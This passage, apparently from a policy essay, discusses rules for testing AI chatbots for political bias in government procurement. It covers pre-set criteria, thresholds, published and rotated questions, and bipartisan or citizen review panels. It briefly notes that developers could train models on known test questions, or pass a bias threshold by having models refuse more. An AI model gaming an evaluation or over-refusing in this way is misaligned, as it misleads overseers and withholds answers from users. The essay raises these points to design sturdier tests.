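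This argument is weaker for factual questions, where an accurate answer can look partisan to both sides. It also supports a different policy from the one the administration adopted. A government guided by shared perception would survey people from both parties and publish the results. Trump's order instead relied on three incidents and named one side's ideas as examples of dogma.

### Rules that limit partisan influence

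The simplest safeguard is to fix the criteria before testing, so that officials can't choose a test after seeing which company fails it. For example, an official could justify excluding Grok for leaning left by citing the 2025 reader survey, or for leaning right by citing Convovo's test. The criteria should also specify the grader, since the scores in *Poli-Bias* depended heavily on which AI model did the grading.

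Energy's clause partly does this by requiring tests that the government has defined or approved, but it doesn't set a threshold for how much bias is too much. A fixed threshold would make it harder for officials to excuse a friendly company. Companies might meet it by having their models refuse more questions, though, so the criteria should also count refusals.

Publishing the questions, answers and scores would let outsiders find mistakes. Critics showed that a 2023 study of ChatGPT had tested an older model, which they could not have done without seeing its methods. GSA's March draft, by contrast, let the government keep its methods secret. Secrecy has one advantage, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them well. A regulator could keep that advantage by publishing each set of questions after using it and writing new ones for the next round. Brookings recommends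 a shared standard that outside evaluators can apply, partly because it found the companies' own tests hard to check.

Cross-party boards are a third possibility, but the evidence for them is mixed. Ordinary raters from opposing sides have reached useful agreement about headlines, chatbot answers and notes on X, but most of them didn't answer to party leaders, as board members might.

Political appointees may behave differently. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, allows at most three members from one party, and needs four votes to act, so a party-line split blocks any decision. An AI board with the same design would protect a company from a complaint that only one party believed, but it would also protect a slanted model if the party that benefited refused to recognize the slant. Randomly chosen citizens who voted on answers without knowing which company's model wrote them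 would have less reason to deadlock. A regulator could try such a panel on a small set of purchases before giving it any power to exclude a model.
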